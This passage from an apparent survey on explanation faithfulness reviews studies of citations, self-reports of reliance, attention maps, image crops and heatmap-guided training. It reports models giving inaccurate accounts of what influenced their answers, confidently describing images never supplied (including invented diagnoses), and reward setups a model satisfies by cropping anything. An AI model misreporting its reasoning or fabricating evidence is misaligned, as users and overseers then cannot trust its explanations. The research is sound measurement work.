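A value of 0 means that the copied part had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing. Copying the model's internal values for the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. Those values apparently recorded whether the document also mentioned Uganda. The values at the answer itself were not among those with the largest effects.

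Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites a document may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check whether the two processes overlap. Checking that a document is about Uganda is also a sensible step before citing it, and it was enough to distinguish the relevant documents from the irrelevant ones, which were about other subjects.

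### Changing the fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the model's answer came from. They replaced a number, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number and had answered from memory if it gave the original.

In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire. Qwen2.5-7B answered that the empire began in 1037 but cited two of the passages anyway. In another, it followed the altered passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967, so its citations were faithful even though its answer was false.

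Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

These rates depend on how believable the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well. An early version of the test left the true date in passage titles, where the model could read it. Correcting this cut the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

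A model can know an answer and still follow the passages it is given. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages, and in 191 of them it followed the altered passages. But the test works by making the passages conflict with the model's memory, so it cannot show which one the model uses when they agree, as in the Berlin example.

Developers often check citations with a second model that judges whether the passage supports the claim. In this experiment, such checkers did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from claims taken from the passages. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. Their data don't quite fit that explanation, because none of the 35 remembered claims from Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage that still contained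 the claimed number. A good checker should have noticed the mismatch. With unaltered passages, though, even a perfect checker would approve a remembered claim that the passage happens to support.

### Statements about what the model relied on

A model can also state what it relied on, and researchers have asked vision-language models for similar reports about their inputs. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON:". There the models had to name any supplied information the answer depended on, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or another AI's answer, or write "none".

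To check these statements, the researchers removed the information and sampled four new answers. Let c be the number of these that still matched the answer the information had pointed to.

| With the information, the model | Without it | The information is |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer it points to | c is 0 or 1 | Influential |
| Gives the answer it points to | c is 2 | Not scored |
| Gives the answer it points to | c is 3 or 4 | Non-influential |
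| Gives a different answer | Any c | Non-influential |

An omission is a failure to name influential information. A false attribution names information that was non-influential. The overall score is

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always writes "none" has an omission rate of 100% and a false-attribution rate of 0%, so it scores 0.5. A model that always names the information also scores 0.5.

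In one example of an omission, a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model agreed and wrote "none", although it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without the suggestion. In one example of a false attribution, a user correctly suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses. The model wrote that it would not have given this answer without the suggestion, but it gave the same answer all four times when the suggestion was absent.

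This definition is narrower than the one for faithful citations. If a model would have answered "Berlin" without document 1, the document counts as non-influential even if the model read the answer there. Zhou and colleagues accept that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) similarly note in *ProvenAI* that removing a passage can shift the model's probabilities without changing the words it produces.

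Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. The models' balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine models named only 1 to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1-sol (17%). GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of non-influential ones. GPT-5.5 did best, naming 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones.

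### Training the statement with answers from reruns

Zhou and colleagues then developed a training method called CREDIT. A model answers questions with supplied information, and the removal test shows whether that information influenced the answer. The researchers keep the model's reasoning and answer, replace the final line with the correct statement, and train the model on the corrected responses. Nobody has to label the examples by hand.

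The table gives results for user suggestions on questions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Omissions, before → after | False attributions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

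Qwen3-8B scored only 0.50 after the same training with shuffled statements, so learning the format was not enough. After it was trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, its reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final line still scored 0.50, so a user who sees only the answer would not have benefited.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and Camburu, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward models for disclosing what affected their decisions. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of that reward and reached only 0.51, but they left out parts of the original method, so their result is not a fair test of it.

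A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it also does well on these questions. The rule scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and on the set of 1,708 questions it scored 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It succeeds mainly because of wrong suggestions, which models rarely adopt unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule treats all answers that agree with the suggestion alike, so it can't identify which of them the suggestion influenced. On those answers, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, so users could learn something from its statements that they couldn't learn from agreement alone.

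The model may have learned which questions it tends to find difficult, and therefore when a suggestion is likely to matter, so the improvement does not prove that it can observe its own reasoning. For answers that adopted the suggestion, a separate classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model, with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's statement raised this to 0.87. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the statements became more accurate.

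The test closest to ordinary citations used passages that argued for wrong answers to science questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B named the passage 98% of the time when the passage had influenced its answer and 65% of the time when it had not. After training, those rates fell to 86 to 92% and 21 to 38%, depending on the training run. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

Training on user suggestions alone made the same model worse at reporting other information. Its balanced accuracy for search-tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. Training on four kinds of information avoided this, but barely improved the model's reporting of answers placed in the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions.

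Running the model again without the information remains more accurate than asking the model. A single rerun matched the four-sample labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, which is slightly optimistic because the rerun was one of the four samples. However, each additional piece of information needs its own rerun, and a user who receives only one response may be unable to run the model again.

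## Vision-language models that show evidence they do not use

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Software can draw the model's attention weights over the image, and the model can crop out a region while it reasons or describe what the image contains. Each of these can fit the question even if the answer came from something else, such as a memorised fact or the question's wording.

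### Attention on the right region

Vision-language models divide an image into patches and give each patch an attention weight, much as text models do with words. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer wrongly because their attention misses the relevant patches. They used images in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each question. The early layers gave most of their attention to the text, but the deeper layers gave much more attention to patches inside the boxes than to other patches, even when the final answer was wrong. One wrong answer mentioned a "nano receiver", probably because those words often appear with "Logitech" in training text.

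The researchers conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. However, as in text models, a high attention weight on an image patch shows only that the model drew on the values stored there, which may not contain the detail needed to answer the question.

Their remedy gives the conclusion some support. They picked the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the human boxes, highlighted the regions those layers attended to most, and gave the model the highlighted image. Accuracy improved in four families of models without further training. The attention in those layers was therefore on useful information that the models had not fully used the first time.

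Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common belief that a sharply focused attention map indicates a trustworthy answer. If mₛ is the share of attention on patch s, the spread of the map is

H = −Σₛ mₛ log mₛ

H, which is low when a few patches receive nearly all the attention, had a correlation of −0.012 with correctness over 3,090 examples. The number of separate areas of high attention had a correlation of 0.001, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of a model did better, with an AUROC of 0.725, and one that used the model's internal values at a single layer reached 0.956.

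These results don't conflict with the finding about boxed evidence, because H measures how concentrated the attention is, not where it falls. Attention focused tightly on a mug gives the same value as attention focused equally tightly on the lamp behind it.

Correctness is also a poor measure of whether a model used the evidence. As with the reading questions, a model can find the right evidence and misread it, or answer correctly without it. For example, if a user asks what colour the coffee in a mug is, the model may answer "brown" whatever the mug contains, and the attention map could still highlight the mug.

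Mann and colleagues came closer to testing use when they hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Accuracy evidently depended on something in those patches, although hiding almost a third of an image could lower it whichever patches were chosen. The study's three models are small, with three to seven billion parameters.

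### Replacing the crop with a wrong one

Some models can zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. The model writes the coordinates of a box, software returns an enlarged crop of that region, and the model continues with the crop added to its input. A crop may seem more convincing than a heatmap because the model specified the region and received the crop.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether the crops affect the answers of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models trained to zoom by reinforcement learning. Let T be the model's written reasoning, V its crops, and A its final answer, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The researchers defined two effects:

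textual effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

visual effect = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T]

Here E is the average over all questions, and do(·) marks the part that the researchers replaced. To alter the text, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options. To alter a crop, they randomly shifted and resized its box so that its IoU with the original box was below a threshold such as 0.1. The model then answered with the wrong region in place of its own crop.

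The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two tests that require finding small details in large photographs. The last two rows are for a model that Liu, Pan and colleagues trained.

| Model | Part replaced | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| DeepEyes | Crop | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
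| Pixel-Reasoner | Crop | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |
| Retrained model | Text | −17.80 | −17.80 | −16.88 |
| Retrained model | Crop | −3.66 | −0.63 | −1.66 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, all the average textual effects were statistically significant, but none of the visual effects were. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the crops.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows, because the researchers measure the visual effect with the text held fixed. Suppose a model zooms in on a distant mug, writes "the mug is green", and answers "green". If the researchers then replace the crop with a picture of a window, the model can still repeat the colour from its own text. The measured visual effect would then be zero even if the model had learned the colour from the crop. The model also still has the full photograph. The two changes are not equally strong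 either, since the altered text points to a particular wrong answer and the altered crop usually just lacks the evidence. Liu, Pan and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic probe that does not strictly identify causes.

In their second analysis, which avoids the problem of the fixed text, they checked whether the crops contained enough information to answer the question. Human annotators judged the crops sufficient for only 44% of Pixel-Reasoner's responses on V* Bench, and GPT-4o answered correctly from the crops alone for 41%. Yet Pixel-Reasoner answered 87% of the same questions correctly. Even by the human figure, it answered at least 43% of the questions correctly with insufficient crops, so it must have used the full photograph or guessed on those.

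### Paying for a useful crop

Liu, Pan and colleagues blame the reward used in training. It depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the model includes crops, but not on what the crops contain. A model can therefore get the full reward by cropping anything and working out the answer some other way. They suspect that the model learns to answer without relying on the crops early in training, when it is still bad at choosing regions.

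Their remedy adds a third term:

reward = r_acc + r_format + α × rₛ × rₘ

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the required format. The term rₛ is 1 if a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term rₘ is the average amount of image data in the crops across several responses to the same question, divided by the amount in this response's crops. With α = 0.5, a response whose crops are sufficient and half the average size earns an extra 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. Without rₘ, the model learned to return very large crops, sometimes the entire photograph, which are sufficient but do not show a user where to look.

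GPT-4o rated the retrained model's crops as sufficient for 76% of responses on V* Bench. But replacing them with wrong crops lowered the model's accuracy there by only 3.66 points, and the average effects on the two HR-Bench tests were not significant. The training improved the displayed evidence much more clearly than it increased the model's measured dependence on it. The test's bias towards small visual effects may explain some of the difference.

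According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), several studies have found that most of the improvement from training models to use image tools comes from the models' own ability, and little from the images the tools return.

### Rewards for boxes in the right place

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained Gemma3-4B to write the coordinates of each important object into its reasoning, as a box or a single point. The model does not receive a crop of the image in return, so the coordinates add no visual information. They then rewarded the model for boxes that overlapped with the correct objects, measured by intersection over union (IoU). The table gives accuracy in percent for the version with boxes.

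| Test | Original model | Trained to write boxes | With the reward for correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 33.3 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 56.7 | 66.8 | 68.1 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial relations) | 49.1 | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial relations) | 22.7 | 34.9 | 37.7 |

The reward helped on all six tests, but most of the improvement came before it was introduced. The reward made no consistent difference for points. A version trained to reason without coordinates scored below the original model, but its responses also became steadily shorter during training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the coordinates.

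Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether the answer depends on the boxes. They could have done so by moving a box to another object and letting the model continue. Writing coordinates might help the model handle an object even if its later reasoning never refers back to them. In that case, a wrong box would leave the answer unchanged.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) includes a causal test in the training itself. The researchers mask the relevant regions of an image and measure how much the model's predictions change at each token t of its response:

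Dₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ p̃ₜ)

Here pₜ and p̃ₜ are the model's probabilities for the next token with the original and the masked image, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. Tokens with a high Dₜ depend on the masked regions. The model gets a bonus if its answer is correct and its attention to the image at those tokens is more than twice its attention elsewhere. The bonus therefore rewards attention to the image at those tokens, not a larger effect of the image on the answer.

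The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL improved from 45.5% to 51.3% on average over seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same examples. Its "faithful use" score on a set of geometry problems also rose, from 63.3% to 66.7%. For this score, Gemini 3 Flash read each response and judged whether the derivation used the visual facts that the response had stated correctly. The score measures whether the text is consistent, and a consistent derivation could still be a post-rationalization.

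The same score does show that a model may not use what it describes, even when its descriptions are longer. Vision-SR1, a model trained with rewards for accurate visual descriptions, stated 75% of the relevant facts but used only 49% of those it stated. In one response it correctly gave an angle as 55° and later treated it as 125°.

DynaMath provides better evidence that training increased reliance on the image. It counts a problem as solved only if the model solves ten visual variants of it, and a memorised answer is unlikely to fit all ten. The new training raised this score from 20.4% to 26.8%, compared with 22.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

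### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

Vision-language models can describe images they were never given, so a description doesn't prove that a model examined the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 200 questions about images that were not attached, covering 20 subjects from X-rays to car number plates. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

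The descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the appropriate microscopic features. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses tended towards serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma, which would be dangerous if a patient's photograph failed to upload.

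Asadi and colleagues then gave four models six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest on medical ones. The explanations the models wrote without images did not noticeably differ from those they wrote with them.

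The mirage score overstates how much of the models' accuracy comes from the text, because it counts lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, so its mirage score is 67%. Random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 23.9 and 45.5 points, a ratio of about 53%. Some questions also include a patient's history, which a doctor would use as well.

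To find out how well a model could do from text alone, the researchers trained the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. They removed the X-rays. On the benchmark's private test set, the model beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The comparison with radiologists is uneven, since the model had been trained on similar questions and could learn which answers tended to be correct. But the result shows that a model can score high on this benchmark and write convincing explanations without seeing an X-ray.

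### Guessing and pretending

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

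They suggest that when the model answers as if the image were there, it may exploit patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when told to guess. This is a hypothesis, since they did not examine the model's internal processing. The added instruction might also have made the model more cautious or changed its reasoning in some other way. Whatever the cause, a model's score when told to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer from the text.

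Asadi and colleagues therefore proposed removing every question that any of the compared models had answered correctly without the image. This left only 23 to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter itself can produce such a low score because it removes the questions where a guess based on the text is right and keeps those where it is wrong. A model that makes the same guess with the image present will then do worse than chance. For this reason, they use the remaining questions only to compare models with one another.

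### When the image is present

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images. To test whether a model uses an image, researchers need pictures that contradict the answer it would give without one.

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a chicken with a third leg. Five models, leading at the time but now old, answered every question about the original pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17% when counting features in the altered pictures. About 76% of their answers about the altered pictures matched the answer the researchers had predicted from familiar facts or patterns. Difficulty with counting alone would not explain why the errors matched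 the expected answer so often. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background, so the surroundings apparently prompted some of the wrong answers.

*Mirage Probes* (2026), a later paper, tried to separate different causes of mirages. It trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models to predict which responses were mirages, and it argues that there are two kinds. In the first, the model answers from patterns in the text without involving its visual representations. In the second, it builds up false visual content internally and answers as if that content came from the image. Removing clues from the questions should reduce the first kind but not the second.

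The evidence for this division is indirect. A response alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the image, so *Mirage Probes* labels responses by comparing what the model writes with and without it. But the two responses may be alike either because the model ignored the image or because the image supported the answer the model would have given without it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes the related criticism that the findings are correlational and that no causal test confirmed the labels for responses with an image.

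*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found mirage rates between 57% and 75% in 14 models, using 19,004 samples that included unrelated and blank images. Adding a separate checker, which measures how well the image matches the question and withholds the answer if the match is poor, reduced the rate to 7.5%. The checker should catch a failed upload, but not a model that receives the right X-ray and answers from the wording of the question.

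*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* instead trains the model to refuse when it has no valid image. The model's remaining errors were mostly in cases where valid and wrong images were hard to tell apart. The paper also found that both of its automatic judges overestimated the mirage rate compared with human checks. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, so their mirage rates may have a similar error, but their measurements of accuracy without images do not depend on that judge.

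### Asking which input decided the answer

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, can say which input they depend on. In one task, models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Each model saw both inputs and stated what it would have answered from the summary alone and from the poster alone. The researchers then gave it each input separately.

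They counted an input as sufficient if the answer from that input alone matched the answer from both inputs. They applied this rule separately to the answers the model had predicted and to the answers it gave. The table shows the results for film genres, as percentages of cases over all ten models.

| Which input is sufficient | According to the model | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | 48.8 | 25.5 |
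| Only the poster | 8.3 | 16.9 |
| Either one | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Neither alone | 14.3 | 38.0 |

The models greatly overestimated how often the text was enough. In the second part of the study, a model received only one input and predicted what it would answer if it also had the other. The models predicted a different list of genres in about 10% of cases (the median over models and inputs), but the list changed in 70%. Some of these changes were small, since adding a single genre counted, but the figure was still 63% under a looser rule for treating two lists as the same.

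The study tested 80 combinations of model, task and missing input across four tasks. In 78 of them, the answers changed more often than the model had predicted, and in the other two they never changed. One task gave the same mathematical graph as text and as a picture, so the second version should have added nothing. The median predicted change was 0%, and the median actual change was 34%.

The prompt may have lowered these predictions, because it told the models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers tested two models without that hint, the median predicted change for film genres rose from 10% to 32%. Across all the alternative wordings, answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 combinations.

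The models could also flag their input as insufficient. When they did so for film genres, the missing input changed the answer in a median of 78% of cases. But they flagged only 14% of the cases in which the answer changed.

Asking for these statements sometimes changed the answers, but the gap remained when Javadov and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same prompt format on both sides. They ran the models without extended reasoning. Turning it on made little difference for the two small models they tested it on, but GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 might do better with it.

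The last task used 55 questions about driving scenes, for which people had marked the camera view that contained the answer. The researchers divided the six views into two sets. When a model's statement identified one set as decisive, that set contained the marked view 97% of the time, compared with 87% when the model's behaviour identified one set. The statements matched the human annotations more closely than the behaviour did, as we would expect if the statements describe where the answer ought to come from, whether or not the model's own answer depended on that view.

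## Training models to give better-looking explanations

In explanation-guided learning, developers train a model so that its explanations match the evidence people would choose. Someone marks the relevant region in the training images, and training penalizes the model for wrong answers and for heatmaps that highlight anything outside that region. Developers hope that a network whose heatmap moves from the price tag to the mug will also stop using the tag. Stammer and colleagues showed with their grey cubes that this can fail when the shortcut is part of the marked object. It can also fail when the shortcut is outside the marked region, like a tag in the corner of a photograph.

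### The penalty

The usual penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Let A_d be 1 if pixel d lies outside the marked region and 0 if it lies inside. Let pₖ be the model's probability for class k, and y the correct class. Apart from a standard term that discourages large weights, training minimizes

loss = −log p_y + λ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)²

The first term penalizes wrong answers, as in ordinary training. The second grows when a tiny change to an unmarked pixel would shift the probabilities, and λ sets the weight of this second term. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ so that the two terms are about equally large. They shrink the gradients outside the marked region because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients inside it should be.

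They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they penalized gradients in the square, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as for digits without squares.

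In another test, two rules classified tiny coloured images equally well. One depended on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but switched to the other rule when Ross and colleagues penalized the corners. In these experiments the penalty changed what the network used as well as its explanation. However, the researchers knew exactly which pixels to penalize because they had built the shortcuts themselves.

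### Keeping the shortcut while satisfying the penalty

The penalty measures the gradient only at the training images. Suppose the tag has brightness t = 2 in every mug photograph and t = 0 in every bowl photograph, and the mug score is

f = min(max(t − 0.5, 0), 1)

The score is 1 for every mug and 0 for every bowl, so the tag alone decides the answer. But the score is flat at both t = 0 and t = 2, so the gradient at the tag and the penalty are both zero in every training image. If the network also responds very slightly to the mug's outline, a gradient heatmap can show only that response. Software usually scales a heatmap to its largest value, so the mug will look bright.

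Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, make the same point for networks in general. If d is a change to the unmarked pixels, the score after the change is approximately

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g · d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient and H describes how the gradient itself changes. The penalty makes g small but does nothing directly about H, which can be very large in a deep network. Ross and colleagues had acknowledged that gradients can be zero far from the boundary between two classes.

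Integrated gradients would still detect the tag, so a penalty on them should be harder to satisfy by accident, although it takes more computation.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) describes a different problem, which is that the two terms of the loss can push the network's weights in opposite directions, so that training slows down or settles on a poor solution. Resck and colleagues left explanations out of their loss because they did not want to "train the explainer". Instead, they trained text classifiers partly on human rationales as inputs, so that the classifiers would base their decisions on those words. This can lower accuracy, because the rationales differ from the full texts the classifiers later receive.

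In all these cases the mismatch between explanation and model arises by accident, but people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Clothing on photo backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether guidance changes a network's behaviour as well as its heatmaps. They pasted small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags onto photographs and trained networks to sort the items into ten classes. Three versions of the dataset each contained a different shortcut: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background photograph that tended to accompany each class, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A fourth version had no shortcut.

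Each version had 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000. In one test set the shortcut matched the class as often as in training, and in the other it matched only by chance. As the shortcut became more reliable in training, ordinary networks did better on the first test set and worse on the second, so they had learned to use the shortcut.

The researchers took four training objectives from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) and added them to the ordinary loss one at a time. In the table, M is 1 inside the item's outline and 0 outside it, and s is the gradient heatmap, scaled to sum to 1.

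| Objective | What the network has to do | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the item when a plain colour replaces everything else | Classification error on the masked image |
| Uncertainty | Give all classes equal probability when the item is covered | KL divergence from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | Keep the heatmap low outside the item | Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) |
| Alignment | Make the heatmap match the outline | 1 − cosine similarity of s and M |

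Sufficiency and uncertainty change the images the network trains on, while invariance and alignment act on the heatmap. The invariance loss equals 1 minus Importance Mass, the share of attribution inside the object. It therefore trains the network to raise the score that researchers later use to judge whether its explanations are plausible.

The two heatmap objectives raised that score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the class. Training on masked images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the heatmaps less. For each objective, the researchers reported the strength λ that gave the highest accuracy on the test with random shortcuts. This favours guidance, because a developer rarely has a test set without the shortcut.

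To find out what the networks were using, Dembinsky and colleagues also showed them incomplete images. Some contained only the item on a plain background, and others contained only the shortcut. The difference

Φ = accuracy with only the item − accuracy with only the shortcut

is positive if the network works better from the item. With the coloured square, the ordinary ResNet-18 worked better from the shortcut at all three strengths. Sufficiency shifted it most reliably towards the item, both for the square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Uncertainty often reduced accuracy on both kinds of image, and the heatmap objectives had smaller and less consistent effects. None of the objectives worked reliably against the tint, which still covers the item after everything around it is gone.

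The heatmaps are another sign that the explanation changed more than the network did. The networks had trained on plain gradients, and the improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients but less well to LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which hide parts of the image instead. If the network had switched from the shortcut to the item, the heatmaps from those three methods should have shifted too. But these methods work with large patches and might miss a small shift.

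### More plausible and less faithful

The most revealing case is a ResNet-18 trained with all four objectives on images where the coloured square matched the class 95% of the time. Its accuracy on images with random squares rose. It became better at naming the item without the square and worse at answering from the square alone, and its heatmaps moved towards the item. Yet faithfulness, measured by whether the answer changes sooner when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first, fell for all six explanation methods.

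Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training changed the heatmap more than it changed the network. In a made-up example, the square accounts for 90% of the original network's decision and gets 90% of the attribution. After training, it accounts for 50% of the decision but gets only 10% of the attribution. The network has improved and the heatmap looks much better, but the heatmap now hides most of the network's remaining reliance on the square.

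The way faithfulness is scored may explain part of the fall. A network that depends on one small square changes its answer as soon as the square is removed, so a heatmap that marks the square gets an excellent score. A network that recognizes a shirt by its whole shape may keep its answer until many pixels are missing, so even a perfect heatmap would score lower. Another result supports this reading. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, training on masked images improved accuracy and reliance on the item, but faithfulness again fell for all six methods. The training objective doesn't use heatmaps, so it can't have adjusted them directly.

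The Vision Transformer, already trained on a large collection of photographs, gave similar results overall but had less room for improvement. The combined objective might have done better if the researchers had tuned its four parts together.

### Better heatmaps and better predictions on X-rays

Similar mismatches had appeared earlier in medical images. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks on two tasks with deliberate shortcuts. In the first, the networks detected an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospitals. In the training images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital and 90% of those without it from the other. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The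 researchers reversed both relationships in the test images.

They compared several ways of using human-marked regions. One method shuffles the pixels outside the region and trains on the resulting images. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for the full image and the shuffled one. GradMask penalizes gradients outside the region, much as Ross and colleagues' method does. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap (IoU) between the gradient heatmap and the marked region.

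| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, GradMask gave the best heatmaps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff gave the best predictions, with heatmaps slightly worse than those from ordinary training. A developer who chose between the two by looking at heatmaps would pick the network that predicts worse. For enlarged hearts, both methods improved heatmaps and predictions together, but the target region was only a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, so a heatmap with a high IoU avoided the patient's shoulders but could still miss the heart.

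Viviano and colleagues suggest why a network can generalize better while its heatmap gets worse. A filter learned from the lungs may also respond to a similar pattern in the shoulder, and the heatmap then includes the shoulder. In a simpler experiment with drawn crosses, they trained a network on images in which the shortcut was always scrambled. The network ignored the shortcut in the test images, but its heatmaps still marked it as important. Clark and colleagues' heatmaps similarly highlighted watermarks that the networks had never seen in training.

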